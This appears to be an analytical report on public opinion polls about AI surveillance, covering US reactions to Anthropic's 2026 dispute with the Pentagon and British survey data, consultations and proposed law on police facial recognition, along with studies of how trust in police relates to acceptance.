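| Oppose using emergency laws to force companies to comply (Morning Consult) | 45% | 57% | 29% | 28 |
| Government should not be able to compel access for military operations (Data for Progress) | 53% | 67% | 36% | 31 |
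| Side with Anthropic over Hegseth (Change Research) | 47% | 78% | 14% | 64 |

The pollsters surveyed different populations, so gaps of similar size shouldn't be ranked. But the parties nearly agree on a principle about unnamed companies, and they are clearly furthest apart when the question mentions Anthropic and a member of Trump's cabinet. Change Research wrote that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines", but 62% of Republicans in its own poll sided with Hegseth.

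Hegseth's name probably made people on both sides firmer in their views. In an Economist/YouGov poll (2026) on March 6–9, 29% of Americans viewed him favourably and 43% unfavourably. The United States was also at war with Iran by then, which may have made some voters less tolerant of a supplier arguing with the military. Voters from military families still preferred Anthropic's side, by 44% to 35%.

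Republicans' answers to the two Data for Progress questions reflect more than party loyalty. They supported letting the government compel access for military operations by 55% to 36%, but opposed letting it do so for citizens' personal data by 52% to 40%. Trump was president in both cases, so a Republican who simply backed the administration would have said yes to both. Roughly one in seven evidently said yes only to the military question.

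Republicans are less settled on surveillance itself. In Morning Consult's survey, 45% of them called AI mass surveillance too dangerous and 40% called it necessary. The pollster presented this as a Republican preference for privacy, but with perhaps 600 Republicans in the sample, the margin of error for that 5-point lead is about 7 points, so they could also be evenly split. More of them agreed on the need for a warrant. Seventy-one percent said that using AI to monitor Americans without one violates the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, almost the same share as among Democrats (74%).

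Some voters rejected Anthropic's position for reasons that had little to do with surveillance. One of Change Research's respondents argued that the company, having accepted $200 million, couldn't then say how the government should use the technology. Another compared Anthropic to a fork manufacturer that forbids customers to eat right-handed. These respondents see the dispute as being about keeping a bargain, but they are wrong about which side wanted to change it. Few voters could have known that both bans were already in the terms when the department signed, and that the department then wanted to change them.

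### Wanting companies to be able to refuse without trusting them

Most Americans want AI companies to be able to restrict what the government does with their products, but few trust those companies. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted on AI decisions, 14% named AI companies and 14% named the military. An independent scientific or ethics board came first with only 22%, and 25% weren't sure. Anthropic's survey, taken before the dispute, found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI.

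These views can be consistent, because people may want a company to be able to refuse the government without trusting the company's judgment. They may only want the government to need someone else's agreement before it acts. Similarly, a bank's customers may have a low opinion of bankers and still be glad that the bank can turn away a police officer who has no warrant. The refusal protects them whether the bank acts on principle or to avoid bad publicity.

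In Morning Consult's survey, 53% of adults wanted AI companies to be able to restrict uses, while 14% named AI companies as the institution they trust. Even if everyone in the 14% also supported giving companies this power, at least 39% of adults, or nearly three-quarters of its supporters, did so without naming companies as the ones they trust. However, respondents seem to have picked only one institution, so some of these supporters may trust AI companies a fair amount but trust an ethics board more.

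This support seems to reflect a wish to check government power, since it is stronger when the power is more threatening to citizens, and the public also wants other checks. Opposition to compelled access was 13 points higher for personal data than for military operations. In Morning Consult's survey, 70% of adults said that AI monitoring without a warrant is unconstitutional. In the Data for Progress survey, 74% wanted Congress either to let the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lapse or to renew it only with limits on buying personal data, while 12% wanted to renew it as it stood.

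YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult U.S. citizens from March 31 to April 2 and found that 75% wanted more regulation of AI, including 48% who wanted much more, while 4% wanted less. This suggests that most Americans don't trust AI companies enough to leave them alone. The public appears to want restraints on both the companies and the government.

Partisanship is the main rival explanation. A Democrat may support Anthropic because it stood up to Trump, and might feel differently about a company that refused to help a Democratic president. The 64-point gap in the Change Research poll suggests that partisanship explains much of the support for Anthropic by name. It explains less of the opposition to compelled analysis of personal data, which a majority of Republicans shared. Views can also depend on which agency is involved, as YouGov found when it asked how readily technology companies should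 give customers' data to the FBI and to ICE.

Researchers could separate these explanations with a survey experiment that randomly varies the president's party, the company or the use of the AI. They could also ask respondents whether a company should be able to refuse when a judge has approved the surveillance. People who want a check on power should mostly side with the judge, who already provides one, while people who trust the company's judgement should still side with the company.

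A company's refusal has weaknesses as a check. It stops working once a competitor agrees, and the company can withdraw it under commercial pressure or to please a new administration, without asking the people it protected. Some respondents seem to have had this in mind, since those who told Change Research they wanted "something else" often called for Congress to write the rules.

### Whether the dispute changed opinion of AI companies

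The clearest reaction came from customers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation* (2026) reported on March 3 that Claude had overtaken OpenAI's ChatGPT in phone app downloads for the first time. According to Digiday, Claude's American downloads rose right after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon on February 28. Given the timing, the dispute likely caused the rise.

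The downloads are still weak evidence of greater trust. Some people may have downloaded Claude out of curiosity because it was in the news, and others to annoy OpenAI or the president. Claude also had only about 10 million users a day, compared with ChatGPT's roughly 900 million users, so a modest number of new customers could make its growth look dramatic. Even a real gain for Anthropic over OpenAI wouldn't mean that people thought better of AI companies as a group.

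Later polls give no sign that trust in AI recovered. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on March 30, found that trust remained low and that more Americans than before expected AI to harm them in daily life. It measured trust in the technology, not in particular developers. Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) interprets the dispute as a sign of a wider breakdown between the companies, the government and the public. That seems more plausible than a recovery of trust, but trust was already low before the dispute, so the dispute can't have created the problem.

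Measuring a change would require asking the same question before and after the dispute. Anthropic plans to repeat its survey of Americans regularly, and the first round ended about two months before Hegseth's ultimatum. A second round could show whether the share who trust AI companies has risen from 15%, but linking any rise to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon would require asking about each company by name.

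## Police facial recognition in England and Wales

British police have used facial recognition since 2017, according to The Record's *British officials seek to expand facial recognition technology use*, but Parliament has yet to pass a law specifically for it. Pollsters have asked the public about the technology in unusual detail, including which crimes it should be used for and on what kinds of street.

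### Fifty vans and no dedicated law

All 43 police forces in England and Wales can run retrospective searches, and by early 2026 thirteen of them also used live facial recognition. The government planned to increase the number of vans with live cameras from ten to 50, so that every force could use one. The psychologists Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray give these figures in an article from the University of Reading. Only South Wales and Gwent used operator-initiated facial recognition at the time.

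Police can now run live facial recognition from fixed cameras instead of a van. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, did this in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits the cameras with 173 arrests and notes that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year before. The cameras may not have caused that fall. Jaffer's *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (2026) reports that a British Transport Police trial at railway stations produced no confirmed match in six months. Crime still fell during those operations, and the force attributed the fall to wider police work and the presence of more officers.

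The police must follow data protection and human rights law, but the civil liberties organisation Liberty complains in *Facial recognition* that there has been "no dedicated law in place". Liberty represented Ed Bridges in the world's first legal challenge to live facial recognition, which he brought against South Wales Police. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The police later resumed using the cameras under new guidance, still without an act of Parliament. The Scottish government, by contrast, says it will make sure that police use is lawful before any begins, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

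Several bodies share oversight, and the Home Office's *Options assessment consultation on a new legal framework* concedes that this makes it "fragmented and difficult to understand". The post of biometrics commissioner was also vacant for almost a year before William Webster, a professor at the University of Stirling, took over in November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

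### Two in three in favour, mostly mildly

The best evidence on public opinion comes from the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), which surveyed a probability sample. Researchers invited 9,676 members of a panel recruited by address, and about 40% took part between January 6 and 24, 2025. The final sample, after quality checks, was 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales.

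The researchers invited extra people from ethnic minorities and South Wales, then weighted the answers to match the population. Weighting reduces precision somewhat, and the Home Office calculates that the sample is as precise as about 2,706 unweighted responses. The margin of error is therefore about 1.9 points. This margin doesn't account for the six in ten who didn't respond, and people who ignore government surveys may well be warier of police cameras than those who answer them.

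Overall, 64% of respondents supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it. Most of the support was mild, with 49% tending to support it and 14% strongly supporting it. A quarter took neither side or weren't sure. Only 25% had heard a lot or a fair amount about police use of the technology, and 11% had never heard of it.

When supporters were asked to pick benefits of facial recognition from a list, 75% chose making it easier to catch criminals and 71% chose finding missing or vulnerable people. Only 23% said it made them feel safer. Most of these supporters seem to have been thinking of a benefit to other people, whereas the privacy calculus usually describes people giving up some privacy for their own safety.

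### How acceptance varies by type of use

The Home Office described four uses of the technology and asked how acceptable each was. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Use | Always | Usually | Sometimes | Never | At least sometimes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrospective, to identify a suspect | 36% | 45% | 16% | 1% | 97% |
| Live, to find a vulnerable person | 31% | 35% | 26% | 5% | 91% |
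| Live, to find a suspect | 24% | 35% | 29% | 8% | 88% |
| Operator-initiated, to check an identity | 17% | 32% | 34% | 11% | 84% |

The last column overstates acceptance because it counts someone who would allow live cameras only to catch a terrorist the same as someone who wants them on every corner. Without the "sometimes" answers, acceptance of live cameras for finding suspects falls from 88% to 59%, and acceptance of operator-initiated checks from 84% to 50%.

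Retrospective searches were at least sometimes acceptable to 97% of respondents, and 64% supported police facial recognition, so at least 33% accepted such searches in some cases without supporting the technology overall.

The low score for operator-initiated checks is surprising. In these checks, an officer uses a phone to photograph one person they already have grounds to stop, whereas a live camera scans everyone who walks past. If people objected mainly to the number of innocent faces scanned, operator-initiated checks should have been more popular than live cameras.

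The wording may be the reason, since police in the live scenario were looking for a suspect, while in the phone scenario an officer "comes across a person in the street" and needs to verify their identity. Acceptance rose when the survey then named specific circumstances. Always or usually using the phone was acceptable to 73% if the person posed a risk of harm and to 72% if the officer suspected them of an offence. The least accepted circumstance, a person refusing to give their details, still reached 57%, compared with 50% for the general question. Unfamiliarity may also have played a part, since 34% had never heard of this use, compared with 9% for retrospective searches. Being photographed by an officer at arm's length is also more personal than walking past a van.

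### Places and crimes

Respondents also chose where live facial recognition would be acceptable. Airports had the most support (81%), followed by riots (79%), train and bus stations (70%) and large sporting events (68%). Support was 61% for shopping centres and high streets, where the police often park the vans. Fewer than half accepted its use in public parks (45%), hospitals (44%), schools (38%), areas around places of worship (38%) and residential streets (37%).

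Risk explains part of this order, but contextual integrity explains the extremes better. Airports already check everyone's identity, so a face scan there changes little about who learns what, whereas people don't have to show identification to walk home.

In the Home Office survey, 64% of respondents in England and Wales accepted live facial recognition at protests and public demonstrations, whereas Boudreaux and colleagues found that 33% of Americans supported using facial recognition to identify people at protests. Attitudes in the two countries may differ, but the questions also differed. The Home Office asked about protests as a place to look for people already on a watchlist, while the American researchers asked about identifying the protesters themselves, which is much closer to what opponents fear.

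Local crime levels affected acceptance more than most changes of location did. 79% thought live facial recognition always or usually acceptable in areas with high crime, compared with 36% in areas with low crime. This is what the privacy calculus predicts. But the question didn't ask people about their own neighbourhood, so some of those who accepted cameras in high-crime areas were accepting them where other people live. The finding would be stronger evidence of a trade-off if residents of those areas had given the same answer about their own streets.

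Acceptance was also higher for more serious offences. It was highest for terrorism, murder and sexual violence. Fewer people accepted facial recognition for fraud and antisocial behaviour, but majorities still accepted both live and retrospective use.

Many of the firmest opponents made exceptions for specific offences. The Home Office showed a list of offences to the 306 people (8% of the sample) who had said that using live facial recognition to find suspects is never acceptable. Of these people, 54% accepted it for murder, 52% for terrorism and 49% for sexual violence. Only 30% still said it was not acceptable for any offence, and 7% weren't sure. Unconditional opponents therefore made up about 2.4% of the whole sample (30% of 8%).

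The opponents who gave those answers may not have changed their minds. Some may have objected to routine patrols and thought the second question was about emergencies. Others may have been reluctant to leave the box for murder unticked. In practice, they also couldn't choose to be scanned for some crimes and not others, because a camera used to find a murderer scans the same passers-by as one used to find a shoplifter.

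Supporters also made exceptions, though the Home Office drew less attention to them. While 88% of the sample found the use of live cameras to look for suspects at least sometimes acceptable, only 37% accepted it in residential streets. At least 51% therefore accepted the cameras in principle but did not choose residential streets.

### What worries people

Misuse or hacking was the most common worry, chosen from a list by 68%, followed by false identification (49%) and a lack of control over what data the police can collect (46%). Far fewer worried that the technology could be biased (20%) or that it was unreliable or inaccurate (19%).

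The top answer combines the fear that hackers will steal police data with the fear that it will be misused, for example by an officer looking up a former girlfriend, as some American police did with licence plate readers. Better computer security would help prevent hacking but do little about misuse. It would have been useful to know how the 68% divided between the two fears.

Only 19% thought the technology unreliable, but 49% feared false identification. These answers are consistent if people believe that mistakes are rare but terrible for the person misidentified. Even a system that is right 99% of the time will flag innocent people if it scans enough faces.

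The human checks meant to catch those mistakes don't always work. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that some investigators hadn't known a retrospective match is only a lead, and that a few officers had relied too heavily on matches, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors also found that the retrospective software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Few respondents had picked bias as a worry almost two years earlier. The Home Office says it has tested a more accurate and unbiased replacement, which forces can begin to use in 2027.

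### Who supports it and who would stay away

Support rose steeply with trust in the police.

| Trust in the police | Respondents | Support police facial recognition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completely | 298 | 81% |
| Somewhat | 2,386 | 72% |
| Not very much | 900 | 46% |
| Not at all | 306 | 30% |

Even among people with no trust at all in the police, only 39% opposed police use of facial recognition, and roughly three in ten had no firm view. People who trust the police may expect fewer abuses, but a survey that asks about trust and support together can't show which leads to the other.

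People aged 55 and over, white people and heterosexual people were more likely to support police use of facial recognition. Men, people under 35, Black people, graduates and lesbian, gay and bisexual people were more likely to oppose it. The survey included only 207 Black respondents and 233 lesbian, gay or bisexual respondents, and the Home Office warns that other factors may explain the differences.

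What people have heard about police facial recognition, and from whom, probably affects their views more than how much they have heard. Most of the groups that were more opposed had heard more about it, but so had people aged 55 and over, who were more supportive. Among the few who knew that their local police used it, 49% had learned about it from social media and 29% from seeing a police van.

The survey also asked whether knowing that live facial recognition was in use would affect people's decision to enter a public area. Two-thirds (67%) said it would make no difference and 8% would be more willing to go. But 17% would consider avoiding the area or spending less time there, and 4% would avoid it completely. People from ethnic minorities were more likely than others to say they might stay away.

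This 21% is a measure of intention, and most of these people have probably never had to act on it, since only 11% of those aware of police facial recognition had seen or heard of it being used in their area. The figure is still troubling for a technology that the police use on high streets and that 64% would accept at demonstrations. If even a quarter of the 21% did as they said, about one person in 20 would change where they go because of cameras meant to find someone else.

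### What other pollsters found

YouGov conducted the first detailed British survey on the subject for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI. *Beyond face value* (2019), the institute's report, found that 70% of 4,109 UK adults thought the police should be able to use facial recognition in criminal investigations, and that 55% wanted the government to limit police use to specific circumstances.

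When they read a description of police use, 29% were uncomfortable. Their most common reasons were that it infringes privacy and that it makes surveillance normal, each chosen by 68% of them. 62% objected that they couldn't opt out or consent, and 60% didn't trust the police to use it ethically. In the whole sample, 46% agreed that the public should be able to consent or opt out and 28% disagreed. Agreement rose to 56% among ethnic minorities. With a live camera, people can opt out only by taking another route.

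In June 2025, King's College London's Policy Institute surveyed more than 2,000 adults in partnership with Liberty. *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK* describes significant gaps in what people knew about the law, particularly about how little regulation there is. The researchers also asked whom the police should put on watchlists and what might change the minds of supporters or opponents.

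The most worried answers come from a 2026 Opinium poll of 2,000 British adults. *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught by 'Big Brother'* (McDonald, 2026) reports that 61% feared that an error could wrongly implicate them in an incident. Although 57% saw live facial recognition as a step towards a surveillance state, 54% agreed that people who have committed no crime shouldn't worry about it, so at least 11% must have held both views (57 + 54 − 100).

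In August, Jaffer reported Opinium's results for London. Seventy percent of Londoners supported some police use of facial recognition, but more than half said police should use it only where there is a clear public benefit and strong safeguards. Two-thirds worried that errors could lead to the arrest of innocent people, and half saw a risk of racial bias.

| Survey | Who answered | Who paid | What the pollster asked about | Result |
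| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2019 | 4,109 UK adults | The institute | Police use in criminal investigations, with safeguards | 70% in favour |
| Home Office, January 2025 | 3,920 people in England and Wales | The Home Office | Use in policing overall | 64% support, 11% oppose |
| McDonald, May 2026 | 2,000 British adults | Face Int | Whether live use is a step towards a surveillance state | 57% agree |
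| Jaffer, August 2026 | Londoners | Face Int | Some police use | 70% support |

### Why the results look so different

The survey results differ less than their headlines suggest. When pollsters asked about police use in general, between 64% and 70% of respondents were in favour, regardless of who funded the poll. The alarming figures come from questions about particular dangers, and the same person can support the technology and worry about those dangers. Jaffer's headline was that most Londoners have concerns, but it is equally true that most of them support the technology.

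Racial bias worried 20% of respondents in the Home Office survey and half of Londoners in the Opinium poll. The form of the question explains the gap. Home Office respondents picked their worries from a list that also included hacking and wrongful identification. A question about bias alone would get a higher figure, as American polls on AI and privacy have shown. London is also more ethnically diverse than the rest of the country, which could account for some of the difference.

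Some survey wording encourages agreement. Opinium found that 54% had an eerie sense that "Big Brother" was watching them, but few people would use that phrase unprompted. People with no strong opinion also tend to agree with statements put to them, which may be why a majority endorsed both the surveillance state and the idea that the innocent have nothing to fear.

The sponsors' interests show more clearly in the choice of questions than in the level of support. The Home Office wants the police to use the technology more, and it gave respondents a list of serious crimes. Face Int sells what it calls "privacy-first" facial verification, so it benefits if buyers worry about how other systems handle errors and stored images. Liberty campaigns for tighter rules, and its joint survey asked about safeguards and knowledge of the law. These are all reasonable things to ask, but a reader who saw only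 one of the surveys would get a lopsided idea of what people think.

Respondents' knowledge of the law may matter most. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 70% depends on the assumption that appropriate safeguards are in place, so many of those people were approving of a regulated system that did not exist. In describing live cameras, the Home Office mentioned that an officer reviews each match, but not that no specific law governs the cameras. Someone who assumes that Parliament has already set limits can support police use and still want the rules that are missing.

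More knowledge wouldn't necessarily reduce support, though. In the Opinium poll, 57% were concerned about how images of their face would be stored. The rule that police delete unmatched faces should reassure some of them. Others have reason to doubt it, because inspectors found that police had kept some arrest photos they should have deleted. An experiment could test this by telling one random group about the deletion rule, another about the lack of a dedicated law and a third about neither, then asking all three whether they support the cameras.

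### Comfort held steady while trust fell

Ritchie and Gray's surveys are the only ones to repeat the same questions over several years. In 2020, 79% of 1,107 people across the UK were comfortable with the police using facial recognition to search for people on watchlists. In January 2026, almost 80% of 1,001 people in England and Wales were comfortable with this use. Over the same period, the share who trusted the police to use it responsibly fell from 63% to about 55%.

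The 8-point fall in trust is about twice the margin of error for the difference, which is roughly 4 points if both samples were random. The second survey left out Scotland and Northern Ireland, but they have only about a tenth of the UK's population, so their absence can't explain a change that large. Differences in who agreed to take part could explain more of it. Two surveys are also too few to show when trust fell or whether it is still falling.

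Support for particular uses barely moved, going from 90% to 89% for criminal investigations and from 86% to 89% for finding missing people. This suggests that people became more worried about the police rather than turning against the technology. In 2021, for example, a serving Metropolitan Police officer used his police identity to abduct Sarah Everard and then murdered her, which badly damaged the force's reputation. Growing awareness of facial recognition is another possible cause. Some members of the 2020 focus groups had thought it existed only in films, and it is easier to trust the police with a technology when you don't think they have it.

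In the 2026 survey, 80% of people were comfortable with watchlist searches and 55% trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly, so at least a quarter were comfortable with the searches but did not trust the police. They may feel that catching a rapist is worth the risk of some misuse, or they may expect any misuse to affect other people. A police force that takes comfort with the searches as a sign of trust will overestimate how much the public trusts it.

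### The consultation

The Home Office opened a public consultation on a new facial recognition law on December 4, 2025, the day it published its survey. It favored expansion, telling Parliament that it wanted a legal framework that would allow use "at significantly greater scale". It announced the 40 extra vans before the consultation closed on February 12, 2026. Silkie Carlo, director of the privacy group Big Brother Watch, said that a government taking the consultation seriously would have halted police use until it was over, Biometric Update reported.

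The consultation drew 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The total of 1,849 is less than half the number of people in the Home Office's survey.

Organisations responding to the Home Office consultation took very different positions. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, supported responsible police use in its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), provided that data protection law stays central. Big Brother Watch, in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), called new law urgent because the technology had spread through police forces and private companies without any specific legislation. The civil liberties group Statewatch went further in its *Submission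 to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, urging the government to stop the expansion at least until there were proper protections.

The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, published on November 4, 2026, concluded that the public supports a specific law but disagrees about what it should contain. The government went further in its press release, saying the consultation had highlighted "strong support" for using facial recognition. Policing minister Sarah Jones said people "by and large" support it but want more assurances, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*.

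The Home Office's survey can support claims about public opinion as a whole, but its consultation can't, and the Home Office said it did not treat the responses as representative. Unlike people chosen by a pollster, consultation respondents select themselves. They have to hear about the consultation, care enough to read a long official document and find the time to reply. Organisations also recruit respondents. Liberty gave its supporters links to the consultation and a tool for answering it. On the other side, techUK, the technology industry's trade body, asked its members for views to include in its own response (*Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*, 2025).

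A consultation can show the reverse of public opinion if opponents are more motivated to respond. In a population of one million divided as in the Home Office survey, 640,000 people would favour police facial recognition and 110,000 would oppose it. If one supporter in 1,000 and one opponent in 100 responded, the government would receive 640 responses in favour and 1,100 against. Opponents would make up 63% of those responses, although supporters outnumber them almost six to one in the population. If ten times as many people on each side responded, the figure would still be 63%, because a larger sample doesn't correct for who chose to respond.

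A consultation is better at gathering arguments than at measuring support. A response from a lawyer who spots a flaw in a draft rule is more useful to the government than many responses that only tick "support". The Home Office also held discussions with under-represented groups, who are less likely to respond to an official document.

### The planned law

The government plans to put the new rules in a Police Reform Bill. They would cover the police and other public bodies, and require facial recognition to be proportionate and "intelligence led", meaning officers would use it only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. Jones said she would not expect the police to use it to find someone with an unpaid parking fine.

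A new independent watchdog would monitor the police and could, in extreme cases, ask a court to stop a force from using facial recognition. Systems would need independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. The police would have to follow a legal code of practice, and a separate code would cover shops and other businesses. Ritchie and Gray had argued for rules that cover all users, because a shop's careless use of the technology can also damage trust in the police.

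These measures address some public worries better than others. A watchdog with real powers could deter misuse but would do less to prevent hacking, which the Home Office survey grouped with misuse as a single worry. Bias testing helps make errors fairer, but innocent people would still face false matches, a concern for about half of the Home Office's respondents. The intelligence rule could keep cameras out of quiet neighbourhoods, where few people want them, but a force that expects to find a wanted person on a residential street could presumably still scan everyone who lives there. The announcement also includes no way to consent or opt out, which 46% of people wanted in 2019.

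Webster (2026) had called the consultation a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*. He welcomed the government's plans on November 17, but listed what they leave open in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, 2026). He asked how the law will define necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a particular use is acceptable, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise. He also asked which safeguards will be in the act and which in the code of practice. Ministers can usually change a code more easily than an act.

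Three days after Webster's statement, Big Brother Watch (2026) reported that 100 Metropolitan Police officers were already trying out operator-initiated facial recognition on London's streets. This was the use that the fewest people in the Home Office survey had found acceptable.

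## Whether trust in the police produces acceptance

In the Home Office survey, 81% of people who completely trust the police supported police facial recognition, compared with 30% of those who don't trust them at all. If trust produces acceptance, a force that wants the public to accept its cameras should earn trust first. The best-known study of whether it does, from London, found a strong link but can't show what causes it, and experiments in several countries have only partly established the cause.

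### The London study

In *Live facial recognition* (2020), Bradford, Yesberg and colleagues analysed a survey of 1,092 Londoners for the London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent body that advises the mayor. The Metropolitan Police had by then run ten trials of live facial recognition cameras in the city. According to the Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel sets out future framework for facial recognition software* (2019), 57% of respondents found police use acceptable, and about 83% did when the police were looking for serious offenders. Half thought the cameras would make them feel safer, and more than a third had concerns about privacy.

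The researchers looked at four attitudes that might predict acceptance: how far people thought the police might use the cameras to intrude into people's lives, how worried they were about crime, how much they trusted officers to do the right thing, and how legitimate they considered the police. Legitimacy includes the belief that the police share one's values and are entitled to decide how to use their powers.

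Concern about privacy was the most important predictor of acceptance. Trust in the police and belief in their legitimacy also predicted it, and both seemed to ease privacy concerns, especially legitimacy. Worry about crime mattered much less than opinions of the police. Three of the researchers, Yesberg, Jackson and Bradford, concluded that people care more about who uses the technology than about what it is used for.

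That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the privacy calculus, in which people who fear crime accept more surveillance to reduce it. But the conclusion goes a little far, since acceptance rose by about 26 points when the survey named serious offenders as the target. Purpose matters to people, even if their own fear of crime only weakly predicts whether they will accept the cameras.

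### How a mediation model works

The claim that trust in the police raises acceptance of AI surveillance partly by easing privacy concerns comes from a mediation model. The model splits the link between trust and acceptance into a part that privacy concerns account for and a part they don't.

The researcher first estimates how much less privacy concern people report for each step up in trust. The researcher then estimates how acceptance varies with privacy concern among people who trust the police equally, and how it varies with trust among people who are equally concerned. The indirect part of the link between trust and acceptance is the first estimate multiplied by the second. The direct part is the third estimate.

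In this invented example, one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. Suppose that people one unit higher in trust are 0.5 units lower in privacy concern, and that among equally trusting people, one more unit of concern goes with 0.4 units less acceptance. The indirect link between trust and acceptance, through privacy concern, is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the direct link is 0.3, the total is 0.5, and privacy concern accounts for two-fifths of it.

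The indirect part covers people who trust the police and therefore don't expect them to pry. The direct part can include people who expect some prying but accept the cameras anyway, because they think the police are entitled to decide. Yesberg and her co-authors allowed for both when they wrote that trust and legitimacy "allay or possibly circumvent" privacy concerns.

This analysis assumes that trust comes first, which one survey can't establish. Accepting the cameras might instead ease people's privacy concerns, which might then raise their trust in the police. With the same invented data, this reversed model gives an indirect part of 0.18 and a direct part of 0.32, and the total is still 0.5. Both models reproduce every correlation among the three attitudes exactly, so no statistical test on those data can distinguish them. The London model has more variables, but adding more attitudes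 from the same questionnaire doesn't show which came first.

The reverse is also plausible, since someone who resents a camera van on the high street may come to think less of the police. *Legitimating practices* (Huq, Jackson and Trinkner, 2017) treated electronic surveillance as one of the police practices on which people base their judgements of legitimacy. Jonathan Jackson worked on both studies, one of which treats surveillance as a cause of attitudes to the police and the other treats acceptance of it as an effect.

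A third factor, such as politics, could also produce both trust and acceptance. In June 2026 the polling company Public First surveyed just over a thousand Londoners for the Police Foundation, a policing think tank. Public First's *Polling Headlines* (2026) reports that 62% of Labour voters trusted the Metropolitan Police, compared with 31% of Green voters. Green voters were also more likely to say that the police have too much power (41%) than too little (28%), while Londoners as a whole were more likely to say too little. A Green voter's general suspicion of state power could easily lower both their trust in the police and their acceptance of cameras, even if neither affected the other.

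The title of LSE's press release on the London study, *Support for increased police powers depends on public trust* (2020), therefore claims more than the data can support. The academic paper uses the more cautious term "predictors" for trust and legitimacy.

A field trial can provide better evidence because it changes how officers are told to act before people form an opinion of them. *Truly free consent?* (Posch, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) applied a mediation model to a Scottish trial of procedurally just policing, in which police aim to treat people fairly and respectfully. The direction of the model's first link is clear, since a person's opinion of an officer can't have caused the officer's instructions. The later links still rest on assumptions, because researchers can't randomly assign people to trust the police. The study also measured people's sense of obligation to obey the police,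 not their acceptance of facial recognition.

### Why losing trust may cost little support

Suppose that trust does cause support. How much would a fall in trust then matter? The Home Office figures allow a rough calculation. Multiplying each group's share of respondents by its level of support, and adding up the results, gives overall support of about 63%, close to the published 64%. (The calculation uses unweighted numbers of respondents.)

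Suppose a tenth of all respondents go from trusting the police "somewhat" to "not very much", and their support falls to the level of the group they join.

| Trust in the police | Support | Share of respondents now | Points of overall support | Share after the fall in trust | Points of overall support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completely | 81% | 7.7% | 6.2 | 7.7% | 6.2 |
| Somewhat | 72% | 61.3% | 44.2 | 51.3% | 37.0 |
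| Not very much | 46% | 23.1% | 10.6 | 33.1% | 15.2 |
| Not at all | 30% | 7.9% | 2.4 | 7.9% | 2.4 |
| Total | | 100% | 63.4 | 100% | 60.8 |

The share of people who trust the police at least somewhat drops from 69% to 59%, but support drops by only 2.6 points, because the tenth of people who lost that trust are 26 points less supportive afterwards. A second survey of the same size might not detect the fall in support, since the margin of error for the difference would be about 2.7 points.

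Support for the technology can differ greatly between people with high and low trust in the police, even if a fall in trust hardly changes overall support. The 51-point gap in support is between people at the two ends of the trust scale, who together make up less than a sixth of the sample. Most people who lose trust move one step down the scale, and many people with little trust support the technology anyway.

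Comfort with watchlist searches held steady in Ritchie and Gray's surveys while trust fell by 8 points, but this doesn't disprove a causal link. At the Home Office's rate, a fall of that size would have reduced support by about 2 points, too little for two surveys of about a thousand people to detect.

A serious scandal could reduce support more. If a tenth of respondents went straight from "somewhat" to "not at all", support would fall by 4.2 points. But people who have only recently lost trust may stay more supportive than those who lost it years ago, in which case even 2.6 points is too high.

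### What experiments have found

Survey experiments can separate causes better because they randomly assign which version of a question each person sees. For *Public Support for State Surveillance*, Ziller and Helbling (2021) ran one in Germany in August 2019 and repeated it in France, Spain and the UK that December. All participants read that governing-party politicians wanted stricter surveillance laws, including a system to store and process data from communications, video surveillance and facial recognition.

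The researchers varied three further details. Some respondents read that the measures would affect all citizens, some read that they would affect only potential criminals, and some were not told whom they would affect. The texts also differed in what they said about data security and in whether they gave the number of recent terrorist attacks and deaths in the country. There were 18 versions in all (3 × 3 × 2).

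| Detail added to the description | Change in support, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| The measures affect all citizens | −0.07 to 0.02 |
| The measures affect only potential criminals | 0.21 to 0.36 |
| Experts found the data far from secure | −0.37 to −0.19 |
| Number of recent terrorist attacks and deaths | 0.26 to 0.48 |

The ranges cover the four countries. An increase of 0.3 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 62nd, so these details have a modest effect. Across all versions, support for the laws ranged from 54% in Germany to 60% in the UK.

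Surprisingly, respondents who read that the measures would affect all citizens were about as supportive as those who read nothing about who would be affected (first row). Perhaps people assume that a system with facial recognition will cover everyone unless they hear otherwise. Ziller and Helbling had also expected poor data security to make surveillance of everyone especially unpopular, and a terrorist threat to make it more acceptable, but they found no clear evidence of either effect.

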